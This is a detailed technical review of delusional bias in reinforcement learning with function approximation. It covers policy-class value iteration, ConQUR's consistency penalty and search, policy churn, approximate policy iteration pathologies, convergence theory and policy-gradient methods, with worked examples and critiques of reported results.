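Taking a2 at s2 and taking it at s3 require opposite signs of θ₁, so Witness finds no parameters for the last two rows. Without this check, value iteration would carry the value of 2 back to s2 and then to s1. The surviving cell had the lower value at s3, so a max there would have discarded it.

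The 2 stays in Q[s2a2], where it is a correct Q-value, but later backups read only from ConQ, so it goes no further.

At s1, taking a2 leads to s2, where every remaining cell has value 0. Taking a1 gives 0.3 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.3 if the policy takes a1 at s4, and 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 if it takes a2 there.

| Cell of ConQ[s1] | Value |
|---|---|
| [s1 ↦ a2] ∩ [s2 ↦ a1] | 0 |
| [s1 ↦ a2] ∩ [s2 ↦ a2] ∩ [s3 ↦ a1] | 0 |
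| [s1 ↦ a1] ∩ [s4 ↦ a1] | 0.3 |
| [s1 ↦ a1] ∩ [s4 ↦ a2] | 0.5 |

Further sweeps change nothing, so PCVI selects the last cell, whose policy earns 0.5. Ordinary Q-learning ended with a policy that earns 0.3.

Witness could return either θ = (−2, 0.5) or θ = (−1, 0) for this cell, since both have the same greedy policy. With the second choice, f_θ assigns 0 to a1 at s1, although the action is worth 0.5. The parameters that PCVI returns therefore define a policy, but its value must be read from the table.

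### Why PCVI finds the best admissible policy

Lu and colleagues prove that for every θ, the value stored in the cell of Q[sa] that contains θ converges to the true Q^{π_θ}(s, a). PCVI therefore returns the best admissible policy from the start state.

The proof follows a single θ through the updates. At each next state, exactly one cell contains θ, so the intersection sum adds exactly the values that belong to π_θ. Its value therefore changes according to

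Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) Q(s′, π_θ(s′)),

which is a tabular backup for a fixed policy. Cells can split from one sweep to the next but never merge, and the number of admissible policies is finite, so the splitting eventually stops. From then on, each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. PCVI is in effect evaluating every admissible policy in parallel.

The computation required depends on the number of cells. Each admissible policy belongs to exactly one cell of a partition, so there can be no more cells than admissible policies. To count the policies, Lu and colleagues describe each one by whether f_θ assigns the second action a higher value than the first, for every state and every pair of actions. With n states and m actions, there are N = n × m(m − 1)/2 such comparisons.

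The Sauer–Shelah lemma limits how many different lists of answers a class can produce. If the VC dimension of these comparisons is d, the number is at most

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d),

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of N. A class that produced more lists than this would produce every combination of answers to some d + 1 questions, which contradicts the definition of d.

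In the four-state example, n = 4 and m = 2, so N = 4. The class is linear with two features, so d = 2 and the bound is 1 + 4 + 6 = 11, compared with 16 deterministic policies. The class can express exactly 8. The lines θ₁ = 0, θ₂ = 0.8θ₁ and θ₂ = −θ₁ divide the plane into six regions, each with a different policy. On the line θ₁ = 0, the two actions tie at both s2 and s3, and the upper and lower halves of the line add two more policies. ConQ[s1] needs only four cells, because policies that differ only in states they never reach from s1 share a cell.

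For a fixed d, the bound grows no faster than N^d. An intersection sum may have to compare every cell of one partition with every cell of another, which squares this number. If one call to Witness takes time w, the theorem gives a running time per sweep of

O(nm × N^{2d} × (m − 1) × w).

The factor m − 1, which is meant to count the intersection sums in each backup, should apparently be up to n − 1, because a backup sums over next states rather than actions. Either way, the running time is polynomial in n and m if d is fixed and Witness runs in polynomial time.

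### Learning from sampled transitions

PCVI needs to know the transition probabilities. Policy-class Q-learning (PCQL) replaces the full backup with a sampled one. After a transition from s to s′ with action a and reward r, it computes

Q[sa] ← (1 − α)Q[sa] ⊕ α(r + γ ConQ[s′])

and then updates ConQ as PCVI does.

Suppose that in the four-state example Q[s1a1] is 0.3 for every θ, the step size α is 0.1, and a sampled transition leads from s1 to s4. The update splits the single cell into two, [s4 ↦ a1] and [s4 ↦ a2]. The first value stays at 0.3, and the second becomes 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × (0.3 + 2) = 0.5. If the next attempt at a1 ends the episode, the second value falls to 0.48. If the step size shrinks over time, this value converges to its true value of 0.5.

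One transition updates the values of all policies, including those the agent is not following. The update needs no importance sampling because the probabilities of the reward and the next state depend only on s and a. PCQL converges to the same values as PCVI under the usual conditions for tabular Q-learning.

### Results in a small grid world

Lu and colleagues tested both algorithms on square grids where the agent starts at the top left and can move in four directions. The bottom-right corner gives a reward of 10, the bottom-left corner 2 and the top-right corner 1, and the discount factor is 0.95. The best route goes down the left side and along the bottom to the bottom-right corner, where the agent stays. If the agent receives the 10 on every step it is there, the total discounted reward from that corner is about 147 on a 4×4 grid and about 133 on a 5×5 grid.

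The linear class used a random feature vector for each state–action pair, with entries drawn from a standard normal distribution. The vectors had four entries on the smaller grid and five on the larger one. Each method ran ten times on each grid, and all methods within a run used the same features. The Q-learning methods explored with ε = 0.7 in episodes of 60 steps.

| | 4×4 grid | 5×5 grid |
|---|---|---|
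| Runs in which value iteration and Q-learning with linear approximation earned zero | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Value of PCVI's policies | comparable to the global optimum | comparable to the global optimum |

Since no reward is negative, a policy with a value of zero never reaches any of the three rewarded corners. PCQL performed about as well as PCVI and needed less time and memory.

The experiment shows that these small classes contain good policies that the standard methods miss, but not how much of the failure is due to delusional bias. The standard methods had to fit their values with four or five random features, while PCVI and PCQL stored exact values in tables and used the features only to restrict the policy. PCVI and PCQL therefore benefited both from removing inconsistent choices and from avoiding approximation error. A tabular method restricted to the same policies, but with an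 ordinary max in its backups, would have separated the two effects. Another useful baseline would have been to draw parameter vectors at random and keep the one with the best policy, which may work well with so few features.

### Adding a function approximator to the values

Storing values in tables prevents generalization to states the agent has not visited. A reviewer of Lu and colleagues' paper objected that the methods are limited on large problems, where function approximation matters most. Su and colleagues, including all three original authors, later acknowledged the same limitation.

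In an appendix, Lu and colleagues describe a variant of PCQL that gives each cell its own regressor, a function with weights w that predicts the values of the cell's policies. The algorithm keeps one list of cells for all states and begins with a single cell, the whole of Θ. When a state first appears, the algorithm splits every cell by the action its policies take there and copies the cell's w to each part. After a transition (s, a, r, s′), it updates only the cells whose policies take action a at s. The target for each cell is r plus the discounted prediction for the action that the cell's policies take at s′.

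On the four-state example with random exploration, this variant ended with eight cells, matching the number of admissible policies counted above. The best cell had w ≈ (−2, 0.5), and its predictions were exact. This is possible because its regressor never has to fit the values of actions its policy doesn't take.

In other cells, the regressor cannot fit the values exactly. A policy that takes a1 at both s1 and s4 has values of 0.3 and 0 in those states, but the single parameter w₂ determines both predictions. With the same visit frequencies as before, the regressor settles at 0.279, as ordinary Q-learning did. The best policy still has the highest prediction in this example, but in a larger problem such errors could rank a worse policy first. The convergence theorem does not cover this variant.

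The algorithm also has to keep the number of cells manageable. If it deletes cells with low values, a later transition may match none of the remaining cells, and ignoring that transition loses data. The algorithm can merge cells instead of deleting them, but this lets some inconsistent values back in.

A cheaper proposal keeps a single regressor and makes only the targets within each batch consistent. For every transition in the batch, the algorithm chooses an action a′ at the next state s′ to use in the target. The choices have to meet two conditions:

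- one admissible policy makes all the chosen next actions together;
- for each transition separately, some admissible policy takes both a at s and the chosen a′ at s′.

For a linear class, Lu and colleagues write this as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each binary variable records whether a transition's target uses a particular next action. One parameter vector θ_g enforces the first condition, and a separate vector for each transition enforces the second. A batch of 100 transitions with four actions therefore needs 400 binary variables and 101 parameter vectors. The program maximizes the sum of the targets, which keeps them as close to the usual max as the conditions allow.

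The printed program computes the values in its targets from θ_g instead of the current regressor. Scaling up θ_g leaves its policy unchanged but can raise the targets without limit, so the program needs either a bound on θ_g or targets computed from the current regressor.

In the four-state example, the second condition rules out the harmful backup at s2. But the method does not record which choices produced the current regressor, so its values can still contain inconsistencies from earlier batches. Another reviewer pointed out that none of these proposals for larger problems had real empirical support and suggested shortening them. The only test in the published paper is on the four-state example, where the regression variant succeeds.

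### What the guarantee costs

The running time is polynomial only for a fixed VC dimension, because the VC dimension is in the exponent. The Sauer–Shelah bound allows about 3.5 million policies on the 4×4 grid with four features and about 610 million on the 5×5 grid with five. The real number of cells may be far smaller, since it depends on which states the agent can reach. Both grids are deterministic, so each backup has only one next state and needs no pairwise intersections. For a neural network, the bound on the VC dimension grows with the number of weights, so the polynomial guarantee is useless in practice even for a small network.

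The NP-hardness of Witness is a second obstacle for neural networks. Lu and colleagues derive it by showing that any binary classification problem can be turned into a list of required actions. According to *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021), researchers have known for more than three decades that training various kinds of network for binary classification is NP-hard. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023) shows that the related training problem for rectified linear units remains NP-hard even when the number of inputs is fixed. These are worst-case results, and gradient descent often finds parameters that fit the data. But PCVI cannot safely prune a cell just because gradient descent failed to find them.

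One reviewer thought that stating the running time in terms of Witness avoided the real difficulty, and suggested tools from constraint satisfaction. The same reviewer asked whether the algorithm would end with an empty partition if the class could not realize the policy. This can happen if a designer imposes contradictory constraints by hand, but not with the greedy policies of a parameterized function, because every θ has a greedy policy. In that case PCVI returns the best policy in the class, even if that policy is poor.

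Finding the best policy in a restricted class is hard in general, so a better algorithm may not avoid all of this computation. Banijamali, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing over a Restricted Policy Class in Markov Decision Processes*, studied agents that choose at random between given base policies at every step, with the same probabilities w in every state. They proved that finding the best w is NP-hard, even approximately. Their proof turns each vertex of a graph into a base policy so that the expected cost is proportional to wᵀ(I + G)w, where G is the graph's adjacency matrix. The minimum of this expression is 1/k, where k is the size of the largest set of vertices with no edges between them, and finding k is a well-known NP-hard problem.

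This does not contradict the PCVI theorem, since the number of base policies grows with the graph, while the theorem holds the VC dimension fixed. PCVI also considers only deterministic greedy policies, whereas the best policy here may have to randomize. With two unconnected vertices, for example, the expression equals 1 for either base policy alone and 1/2 for an equal mixture.

Finding a linear function with a small worst-case Bellman error is also NP-hard. PCVI does not attempt this, and Lu and colleagues expect its values to often have a larger Bellman error than those of standard methods. A reviewer thought this might be the most important remark in the paper, because a small Bellman error may matter little if the backups used to compute the values rely on actions the agent cannot take together.

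### Heavy training for a small policy

The reviewer who found the algorithm too computationally demanding for most interesting problems also suggested using it to prepare policies for devices with cheap hardware. Such a device can run only a simple policy, but its designer has plenty of computing power to compute it. A small policy class has a low VC dimension, which keeps the number of cells down, and the deployed device needs only θ and the features. Lu and colleagues did not test this use.

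Later work on small decision trees comes close to that use, though it doesn't build on PCVI. A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold until it reaches an action. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) use a mixed-integer program to search for the best tree of a given size in a known environment. The program's main variables are the discounted numbers of times the policy takes each action in each state. It maximizes the total reward from these actions and allows only the actions that the tree selects. The solver finds better trees as it runs and, given enough time, proves that no tree of that size is better.

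In 8 of 13 environments, a tree with seven decision nodes performed close to the best unrestricted policy. Optimizing the tree directly also worked better than training it to imitate a stronger policy, because imitation used part of the tree for states that the small policy never visits. An algorithm therefore has to choose a restricted policy by that policy's return, as PCVI does, rather than by its resemblance to an unrestricted policy.

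Scale remains a problem for trees too. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical range of Vos and Verwer's method at about 1,000 to 10,000 states. The SPOT method alternates between evaluating the current tree and finding the best tree for those values. This breaks the problem into smaller parts, but the proof that it reaches the best policy assumes that some tree in the class is optimal among all policies, an assumption PCVI does not need.

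With an hour of computation and trees of depth three, SPOT beat the earlier method on five of nine problems. On one problem with 4,093 states, SPOT reached a normalized return of −0.01 and the earlier method reached 0.05. SPOT reached 0.64 when it started from a tree that the earlier method had found in five minutes, so an hour had not been enough for either method alone to find the best small tree.

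## Reducing inconsistent updates in deep Q-networks

PCVI and PCQL are impractical for neural networks. ConQUR, which Su and colleagues published in 2020, drops their guarantee so that it can work with deep Q-networks. It penalizes Q-values that conflict with the action choices behind the network's targets, and it searches over several Q-functions based on different choices.

### A penalty for abandoned choices

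For each transition (s, a, r, s′), ConQUR stores the pair (s′, σ(s′)) in a consistency buffer, B, where σ(s′) is the action whose value the target uses. Exact consistency would require the greedy policy to take the recorded action in every recorded state. Even for a linear class, enforcing this would make each fit a constrained least-squares problem, and the number of constraints would grow with the data.

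Su and colleagues replace the constraints with a soft penalty:

C_θ(s′, σ(s′)) = Σ_a′ max(0, Q_θ(s′, a′) − Q_θ(s′, σ(s′)))

Every action that now has a higher value than the recorded action adds the difference to the penalty. Suppose the current values of three actions at s′ are 5, 4 and 4.6.

| Recorded action | Its current value | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 5 | 0 |
| a2 | 4 | (5 − 4) + (4.6 − 4) = 1.6 |
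| a3 | 4.6 | 5 − 4.6 = 0.4 |

If the recorded action is a2, the penalty pushes its value up twice as strongly as it pushes each of the other two down. The full loss adds the penalties to the usual squared errors:

Σ (r + γQ_old(s′, σ(s′)) − Q_θ(s, a))² + λ Σ_B C_θ(s′, σ(s′))

Here Q_old is the earlier function that supplies the targets, and λ is the penalty weight. (The printed update rule adds the gradient of the penalty, but lowering the loss requires subtracting it, so the sign is presumably a misprint.)

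The penalty can be zero even when the choices are inconsistent. Su and colleagues state that the choices are consistent exactly when some θ brings the total penalty to zero, but a function that gives every action the same value has zero penalty for any set of recorded choices. In the four-state example, θ = (0, 0) gives such a function. The linear feasibility test avoids this problem by requiring a margin between the values. In ConQUR, the squared errors discourage this trivial solution, but the penalty can still shrink just because the action values move closer together.

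The buffer also omits the action a whose value the agent is updating. In the four-state example, the harmful conflict is between that action, a2 at s2, and the next action, a2 at s3. Once Q-learning has settled on the worse policy, its targets use a1 at s2, a2 at s3 and a1 at s4. The greedy policy already chooses these actions, so the penalty on them is zero and the agent keeps that policy.

The search can change this by trying other choices. If it commits to a2 at s4, the value of a1 is still 0.047 higher than that of a2 at the fixed point without a penalty. The penalty closes this gap, but the penalty is zero when the two values are equal, so it does not by itself make a2's value higher. Su and colleagues report that the full method, with the search, found the best admissible policy in this example.

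### Setting the penalty weight

Su and colleagues tested the penalty without the search, using weights (λ) of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and recommend 0.5 as a setting that works well across games. This value depends on the scale of the rewards, which they clipped to between −1 and 1. If all rewards were ten times larger, the squared errors would grow a hundredfold and the penalty only tenfold, so λ would have to be 5 to keep the same balance.

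They raise the weight gradually from zero:

λ_t = λ_final × t/(t + 2,000,000)

For a final weight of 0.5, λ is 0.25 after two million steps and about 0.42 after ten million. Without the gradual increase, the network tended to keep favoring poor early action choices.

Weighting consistency too heavily lowers the return. In Space Invaders, a weight of 0.5 improved both DQN and double DQN, but performance fell at 2. With the search, results in Alien improved as λ rose from 1 to 10 and declined at 100 and 1,000, while in Atlantis every increase made them worse. The size of the penalty can't be used to detect the problem, because a network that keeps bad early choices can have a very low penalty. A designer therefore has to compare returns with those of a run at λ = 0, ideally using new random seeds after choosing the weight.

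### Searching over several Q-functions

PCQL tracks every combination of choices that an admissible policy can make. ConQUR tracks only a few, each with its own Q-function and its own consistency buffer, which plays the role of an information set. The search alternates between two phases:

1. In an expansion phase, it selects the best-scoring Q-functions and creates several children of each. Each child gets its own next actions for the new batch, drawn at random with probabilities proportional to e^{Q(s′, a′)/τ}, and the child learns from the resulting targets.
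2. In a dive phase, each Q-function continues alone for several batches with the usual highest-valued actions and the penalty.

The temperature τ controls how often the search tries lower-valued actions. If three actions have values 5, 4 and 4.6 and τ = 1, the search picks them with probabilities of about 49%, 18% and 33%. It tries lower-valued actions because choosing the highest-valued action in one state may rule out a better choice in another state later.

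The main Atari experiment trained 16 Q-functions in parallel. Each expansion gave four children to each of the best four Q-functions, and nine batches of diving followed. The search kept a pool of up to 46 candidates so that it could return to one it had passed over. The best-scoring Q-function collected the next batch of data.

The score was the squared Bellman error plus the penalty. On nine games, Su and colleagues compared this with scoring each candidate by running its policy. They write that running the policies tends to give better results, but the Bellman-based score, which takes less computation, did better in five of the nine games. Bellman error is a poor way to compare different methods, but these candidates all came from the same method and starting network.

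Computation and memory grow in proportion to the number of Q-functions. The penalty alone adds almost nothing to the cost of DQN.

### The penalty alone on 19 games

Su and colleagues first added the penalty to DQN and double DQN on 19 arbitrarily chosen Atari games, without the search. At λ = 0.5, the penalty improved each algorithm in 11 games. This is weak evidence, because a fair coin gives at least 11 heads in 19 tosses about a third of the time.

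With the best of the five weights chosen for each game, the penalty beats DQN in 15 of the 19 games in the paper's table (all but three, according to the text) and beats double DQN in 17. Choosing the weight by its result inflates these counts. Even if the penalty had no effect and the scores differed only by noise, the best of five runs would beat a single baseline run five times out of six, or in about 16 of 19 games.

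Some of the differences are large. DQN's score rose from 5,533 to 10,520 in Zaxxon and from 4,206 to 7,613 in Time Pilot. But in Seaquest, double DQN scored 7,970 with the best penalty weight, compared with 12,063 without a penalty. The plots show the largest value within each window of 30 steps over roughly two to five runs, so it is hard to tell how much of any one difference is noise.

Su and colleagues also note that DQN with the penalty beat plain double DQN in 15 games, and they suggest that the penalty addresses an error other than maximization bias. But their table shows that plain DQN already beat double DQN in nine of those games.

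### Retraining the last layer on 59 games

For the full method, Su and colleagues started from DQNs already trained on 200 million frames of each game. They froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer on 4 million more frames, which amounts to training a linear model on fixed features.

They compared the result with the pre-trained network and with a "multi-DQN" baseline. The baseline retrained the last layers of 16 independent copies on the same amount of data, without the penalty or the search.

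The average gain over the pre-trained network was 189%, with two games contributing about half of it. The paper lists Venture at 35 times its original score and Elevator Action at 23 times, but the table gives both games a starting score of zero, so neither ratio is properly defined.

| Game | Pre-trained network | Multi-DQN | ConQUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture | 0.00 | 3.64 | 37.37 |
| Elevator Action | 0.00 | 28.67 | 24.67 |
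| Tutankham | 36.07 | 220.90 | 252.51 |
| Solaris | 285.46 | 1,202.89 | 1,991.33 |

The median gain, calculated from the published scores, is about 53% for ConQUR and about 40% for multi-DQN. Most of the typical improvement therefore came from retraining several last layers and keeping the best one. Su and colleagues add that part of the improvement may come from the original networks having been trained in games that sometimes repeated the agent's previous action.

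The comparison with multi-DQN, at λ = 10 and averaged over five runs, is more informative:

| ConQUR's score relative to multi-DQN | Number of games |
|---|---|
| At least 10% higher | 16 |
| 1% to 10% higher | 19 |
| Within 1% | 16 |
| More than 1% lower | 8 |

ConQUR beat the baseline far more often than it lost to it, though usually by a modest margin. The appendix gives an average advantage of 24.5%, excluding games where the baseline scored zero. Removing one game, Venture, lowers this average to about 8%.

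With eight Q-functions instead of 16, ConQUR's average advantage over the baseline was 19.6%. Su and colleagues take the difference as a strong indication that a larger search increases the advantage. But about two-thirds of the difference comes from one game, Journey Escape, where ConQUR scored far below the baseline with eight Q-functions and less far below it with 16.

These scores come from a 2015 network design, and the paper does not compare them with those of the strongest Atari agents of 2020, so they are useful only for judging ConQUR against its own baselines.

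### Do the gains measure delusion?

Su and colleagues infer delusional bias from higher scores, but this inference holds only if the penalty and the search raise scores solely by reducing that bias.

ConQUR's gains cannot come from better features, because the features were frozen. Extra training and 16 attempts don't explain them either, because the multi-DQN baseline had both. But ConQUR also differs from that baseline in that it has the penalty, draws some next actions at random, and replaces poor candidates with children of better ones. Running the same search at λ = 0 would have separated the effect of the penalty from the rest.

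The results for the penalty alone are harder to attribute to delusion. Su and colleagues point out in their appendix that DQN's delayed copy of the network picks all the next actions between two updates of the copy, so those actions are already consistent. In this experiment, the buffer held only pairs from the current batch. If the delayed copy picked the actions in those pairs, there was no inconsistency among them to remove, and the penalty measured how far the network's greedy policy had moved since the copy was last updated.

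In Double DQN, the current network picks the next actions, so each recorded action has the highest value by definition and the penalty is exactly zero. The penalty can only have had an effect if the recorded actions came from a different version of the network, and the paper does not explain this.

### Policy churn as a rival explanation

A penalty on changes to the greedy action could help by making training more stable. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, found that the greedy action of a typical DQN agent changes in about 10% of states after a single update. They had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, and the median answer was 1,000.

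A shortage of capacity probably doesn't cause the churn, because networks with more or wider layers had more of it. Churn also persisted when Schaul and colleagues held the data fixed and replaced the bootstrapped targets with observed returns. They attribute it to noisy updates that change a deep network's outputs in every state.

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, tested a penalty aimed at churn. Their method, CHAIN, penalizes the squared change in Q-values between successive versions of the network, measured on a separate batch of data:

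average of (Q_θ(s, a) − Q_previous(s, a))²

This formula does not depend on which policies the class can express. The researchers added the penalty to double DQN on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, and ran each setting with six random seeds. The penalty reduced the changes in greedy actions, and scores improved consistently, most clearly in Asterix and Seaquest.

ConQUR's penalty differs in allowing any change in values that keeps the recorded action ranked highest. Su and colleagues make the same distinction between their method and an earlier penalty on value changes. But keeping that action ranked highest also reduces churn, and CHAIN's success shows that a stabilizing penalty can raise scores even if it isn't designed to address delusional bias.

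Churn is a less convincing explanation for the last-layer experiment, because ConQUR's last layer is linear and Schaul and colleagues found that churn dropped dramatically when they trained a linear function instead of a deep network. The consistency buffer in the last-layer experiment also held all earlier choices, not just those of the current batch, so it could contain real conflicts. The gains over multi-DQN are therefore better evidence of delusion than the penalty-only results, although the search could also have caused the gains.

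Churn may also help explain why a large λ does harm. Schaul and colleagues found that in some games the agent scored lower when it acted with a delayed copy of the network, whose greedy policy changes less often, because the changing policy had been providing useful exploration. A strong consistency penalty might remove some of this exploration as well as committing the agent to poor choices, but neither paper tests this.

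### Little direct follow-up

ConQUR appears to have no published replication or direct retest up to 2026. Later papers mostly mention delusional bias in passing. *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (2022) cites the 2018 work by Lu and colleagues, among others, on biases that can prevent an agent from learning, then studies overestimation. Tang and Berseth list both papers on delusional bias as related work but do not compare CHAIN with ConQUR.

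The last-layer setting would allow a more direct test, because the linear feasibility test applies to it. A researcher could record the next actions used to compute the targets, along with the actions being updated, and check whether any one last layer can produce them all. The check would need actions from many batches, because a single batch of 32 transitions would rarely reveal a conflict. Each action has its own weights on 512 features, so the layer can produce any combination of actions in up to 512 states whose feature vectors are linearly independent.

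If the test found conflicts, the researcher could replace only the inconsistent targets and retrain, then compare the result with a control run that replaces the same number of randomly chosen targets. If replacing the inconsistent targets raised scores more, that would be direct evidence that delusional bias had been lowering them.

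## Optimizing the policy directly instead of trusting greedy values

PCVI and ConQUR keep value backups but try to limit them to action choices that one policy can make together. A designer can instead search among the policies the model can express and compare their returns directly. This comparison uses no fitted value function, so value errors cannot make a bad policy look good. It is most useful when alternating between evaluating a policy and acting greedily on the result leads away from the best policy, which can happen even without a max in the backup.

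### Exact values on the visited states, and a worse policy

Kenny Young and Richard Sutton built three small examples of this failure in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*. Every episode starts in state A. The left path goes through B and D, and the right path goes through C and E. Without discounting, the left path earns 0 in total and the right path earns 2. State A has its own parameter, B and E share a second, and C and D share a third. The examples differ only in the order of the rewards along the two paths.

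The algorithm, approximate policy iteration, alternates between two steps. It fits state values to the complete returns of the current policy, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it. Then it picks the action at A that leads to the state with the higher fitted value.

In the worst of the three examples, the true values are 0 for B, −1 for D, 2 for C and 3 for E. A policy that goes left visits only B and D, and the fit is exact for both. But C shares D's parameter and so gets a value of −1, which is lower than B's 0, so left looks better. A policy that goes right visits only C and E, and the fit is exact for those too. But B shares E's parameter and so gets a value of 3, which is higher than C's 2, so left looks better again. The algorithm therefore ends up going left from any starting policy, although the class can express the better policy of going right and can fit its values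 exactly on the states it visits.

| Example | True values of B, D | True values of C, E | Fitted B, C after going left | Fitted B, C after going right | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst policy | 0, −1 | 2, 3 | 0, −1 | 3, 2 | always ends with left |
| Two fixed points | 0, −1 | 2, −1 | 0, −1 | −1, 2 | keeps the current policy |
| Oscillation | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 0, 1 | 3, 2 | switches every round |

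The greedy step relies on the value of a state that the current policy never visits, and the shared parameters make that value arbitrary. An agent that averaged the complete returns after each action at A would learn values of 0 and 2 and go right. The failure therefore happens only when the agent judges an action by the fitted value of the next state, as approximate policy iteration does explicitly and Q-learning does through its backups.

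Young and Sutton also trained DQN on versions of these problems in which no two states had the same input. With two hidden units, 23 of 30 runs on the worst-case example settled on values that favoured the inferior policy, and the other seven oscillated. On the example with two fixed points, every run eventually found the better policy. With four hidden units, the agent learned to perform well on all three examples, though very slowly on the worst-case one.

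### Oscillation and chattering

SARSA is a variant of Q-learning whose target, r + γf(s′, a′), uses the action the agent takes next instead of the max over actions. Geoffrey Gordon observed in 1996 that SARSA with linear features and an ε-greedy policy can oscillate forever. Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022) recount in *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* that the oscillation can continue even when the step size shrinks. Gordon later proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* that the parameters approach a bounded region and so cannot diverge.

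In the oscillating example, if the agent goes right in a fraction ρ of episodes, the best fit is 3ρ for B and 1 + ρ for C. Right looks better when ρ is below 1/2, and left when it is above. An agent that learns in small steps therefore stays near the point where both values are 1.5, going right about half the time and earning about 1 instead of 2. Smaller steps keep the parameters closer to this point, but the greedy action still switches back and forth, which is called chattering.

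Gopalan and Thoppe describe the general case by dividing the parameter space into regions, one for each greedy policy. Within a region, the expected updates pull the parameters toward a single point set by that region's policy. If the point lies inside its own region, the parameters can settle there. If the updates in each of two neighbouring regions pull the parameters into the other, the parameters chatter along the boundary. In one of their examples, with four deterministic policies, Q-learning reaches the worst policy from every starting point.

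In the survey *Approximate policy iteration* (2011), Dimitri Bertsekas wrote of policy oscillations that "it is clear that they give serious reason for concern". His slides from the same year, *Pathologies of Approximate Policy Iteration in Dynamic Programming*, distinguish failures caused by approximation from those caused by simulation noise. More data can reduce simulation noise, but Young and Sutton's examples have no such noise.

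### What the convergence results leave open

Recent theory has made it less likely that linear Q-learning will diverge, but says little about the policy it learns. The 2025 result of Liu and colleagues bounds the expected squared length of the parameter vector w after t steps:

E‖w_t‖² ≤ c_t‖w₀‖² + B

Here c_t shrinks to zero and B is a constant. Each update reduces the squared length by a fraction proportional to the step size, but can also add an amount proportional to the step size. Because both effects scale with the step size, smaller steps do not lower the level at which they balance. With a table, the added error shrinks roughly with the square of the step size, so it goes to zero and the values converge to Q∗.

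The result leaves the Q-learning update unchanged but relies on a smoothed ε-greedy policy. Instead of taking the greedy action, the agent samples from a softmax, which gives higher-valued actions higher probabilities. The softmax depends less on the size of the values as the parameters grow. On Baird's counterexample, a seven-state problem known to make Q-learning diverge, the parameters stayed bounded in all ten test runs. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) adds a rate that holds with probability one for individual runs, and notes that its results also apply to SARSA.

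None of these bounds rules out a bad policy. Scaling down the parameters of a linear class does not change the greedy policy, so even a small ball around zero contains parameters for every admissible policy.

Parameters that stay bounded may also have several possible limits. *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (Mehta and Meyn, 2026) gives an example with two states, two actions and γ = 0.75, where the agent minimizes cost. The two-parameter class contains the true Q-function, but also a misleading function that matches a worse policy's Q-values at every state–action pair that policy visits. Starting in the first state, the best policy costs 2.9 and the worse one 6.6. (The paper prints 3.56 for the second figure, but its costs and transition probabilities give 6.56.) Following the worse policy but taking the other action on the first step would lower the cost to 5.1, but the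 misleading function puts it at 8.6.

If the agent acts at random only one time in a thousand, Q-learning has two stable solutions, one near each function. If it always acts at random, only the correct solution remains. Random behaviour does not always help, though. Mehta and Meyn also give a one-parameter problem in which Q-learning on random behaviour is unstable and may have no solution. They recommend running the algorithm several times, estimating each resulting policy's return by simulation, and keeping the best policy, which amounts to a simple policy search.

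SARSA provably converges to a single point if the policy changes smoothly and slowly enough as the values change. *Finite-Sample Analysis for SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2019) relies on this condition, and *Convergence of SARSA with linear function approximation* (2023) proves convergence with probability one under a similar one. The condition can make the policy nearly useless. A softmax policy, which picks actions with probabilities proportional to e^{Q/τ}, changes slowly when the temperature τ is high. If two actions differ in value by 1 and τ = 10, the agent picks the better one only 52.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues drop the condition and allow sharper policies, but they prove convergence only to a bounded region, and only for a version of SARSA that keeps the parameters inside a fixed ball.

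*A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) bounds Q-learning's distance to a single point if errors shrink at a geometric rate no matter how the greedy policy switches during learning. Such a condition rules out a second solution, but the only solution can still be bad. In Young and Sutton's worst-case example, approximate policy iteration has only one fixed point, and it is the wrong policy.

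### Following the gradient of the return

A policy-gradient method adjusts the parameters of a randomized policy π_θ in the direction that raises its expected return J. The basic version, REINFORCE, runs an episode, observes its return G, and estimates the gradient from

∇J(θ) = E[G Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)].

In the worst-case example, only the choice at A matters. Suppose the policy goes right with probability ρ = 1/(1 + e^{−z}), where z is the adjustable parameter. The expected return is 2ρ, and its derivative with respect to z is 2ρ(1 − ρ). This is always positive, so the expected update makes going right more likely, whatever the starting value of z.

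An actor-critic method replaces some or all of the observed return with estimates from a learned value function, called the critic. In this example the critic's best fit is 3ρ for B and 3ρ − 1 for C. If the policy learns from the difference between these values, its expected update is

ρ(1 − ρ)[(3ρ − 1) − 3ρ] = −ρ(1 − ρ),

which has the wrong sign for every ρ. Young and Sutton confirmed this by simulation. Q-learning and two actor-critic methods, one with a critic trained on complete returns, consistently reached the inferior policy over 30 runs each. Updating the policy gradually therefore does not help if the direction comes from a biased critic.

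REINFORCE avoids this bias, but its gradient estimates can be very noisy. Suppose both actions earned 100 more, so left earned 100 and right 102. At ρ = 1/2 the gradient would still be 0.5, but a single episode would give an estimate of either 51 or −50. The agent would need about 255,000 episodes to reduce the standard error to 0.1.

Subtracting a constant baseline of 101 from every return makes both estimates 0.5. A baseline that depends only on the state leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so even an inaccurate critic can supply it without adding bias. Bias arises when the critic's estimates replace the rewards that follow an action. Mehta and Meyn point out that the actor-critic methods now popular reduce variance but no longer follow an unbiased estimate of the gradient.

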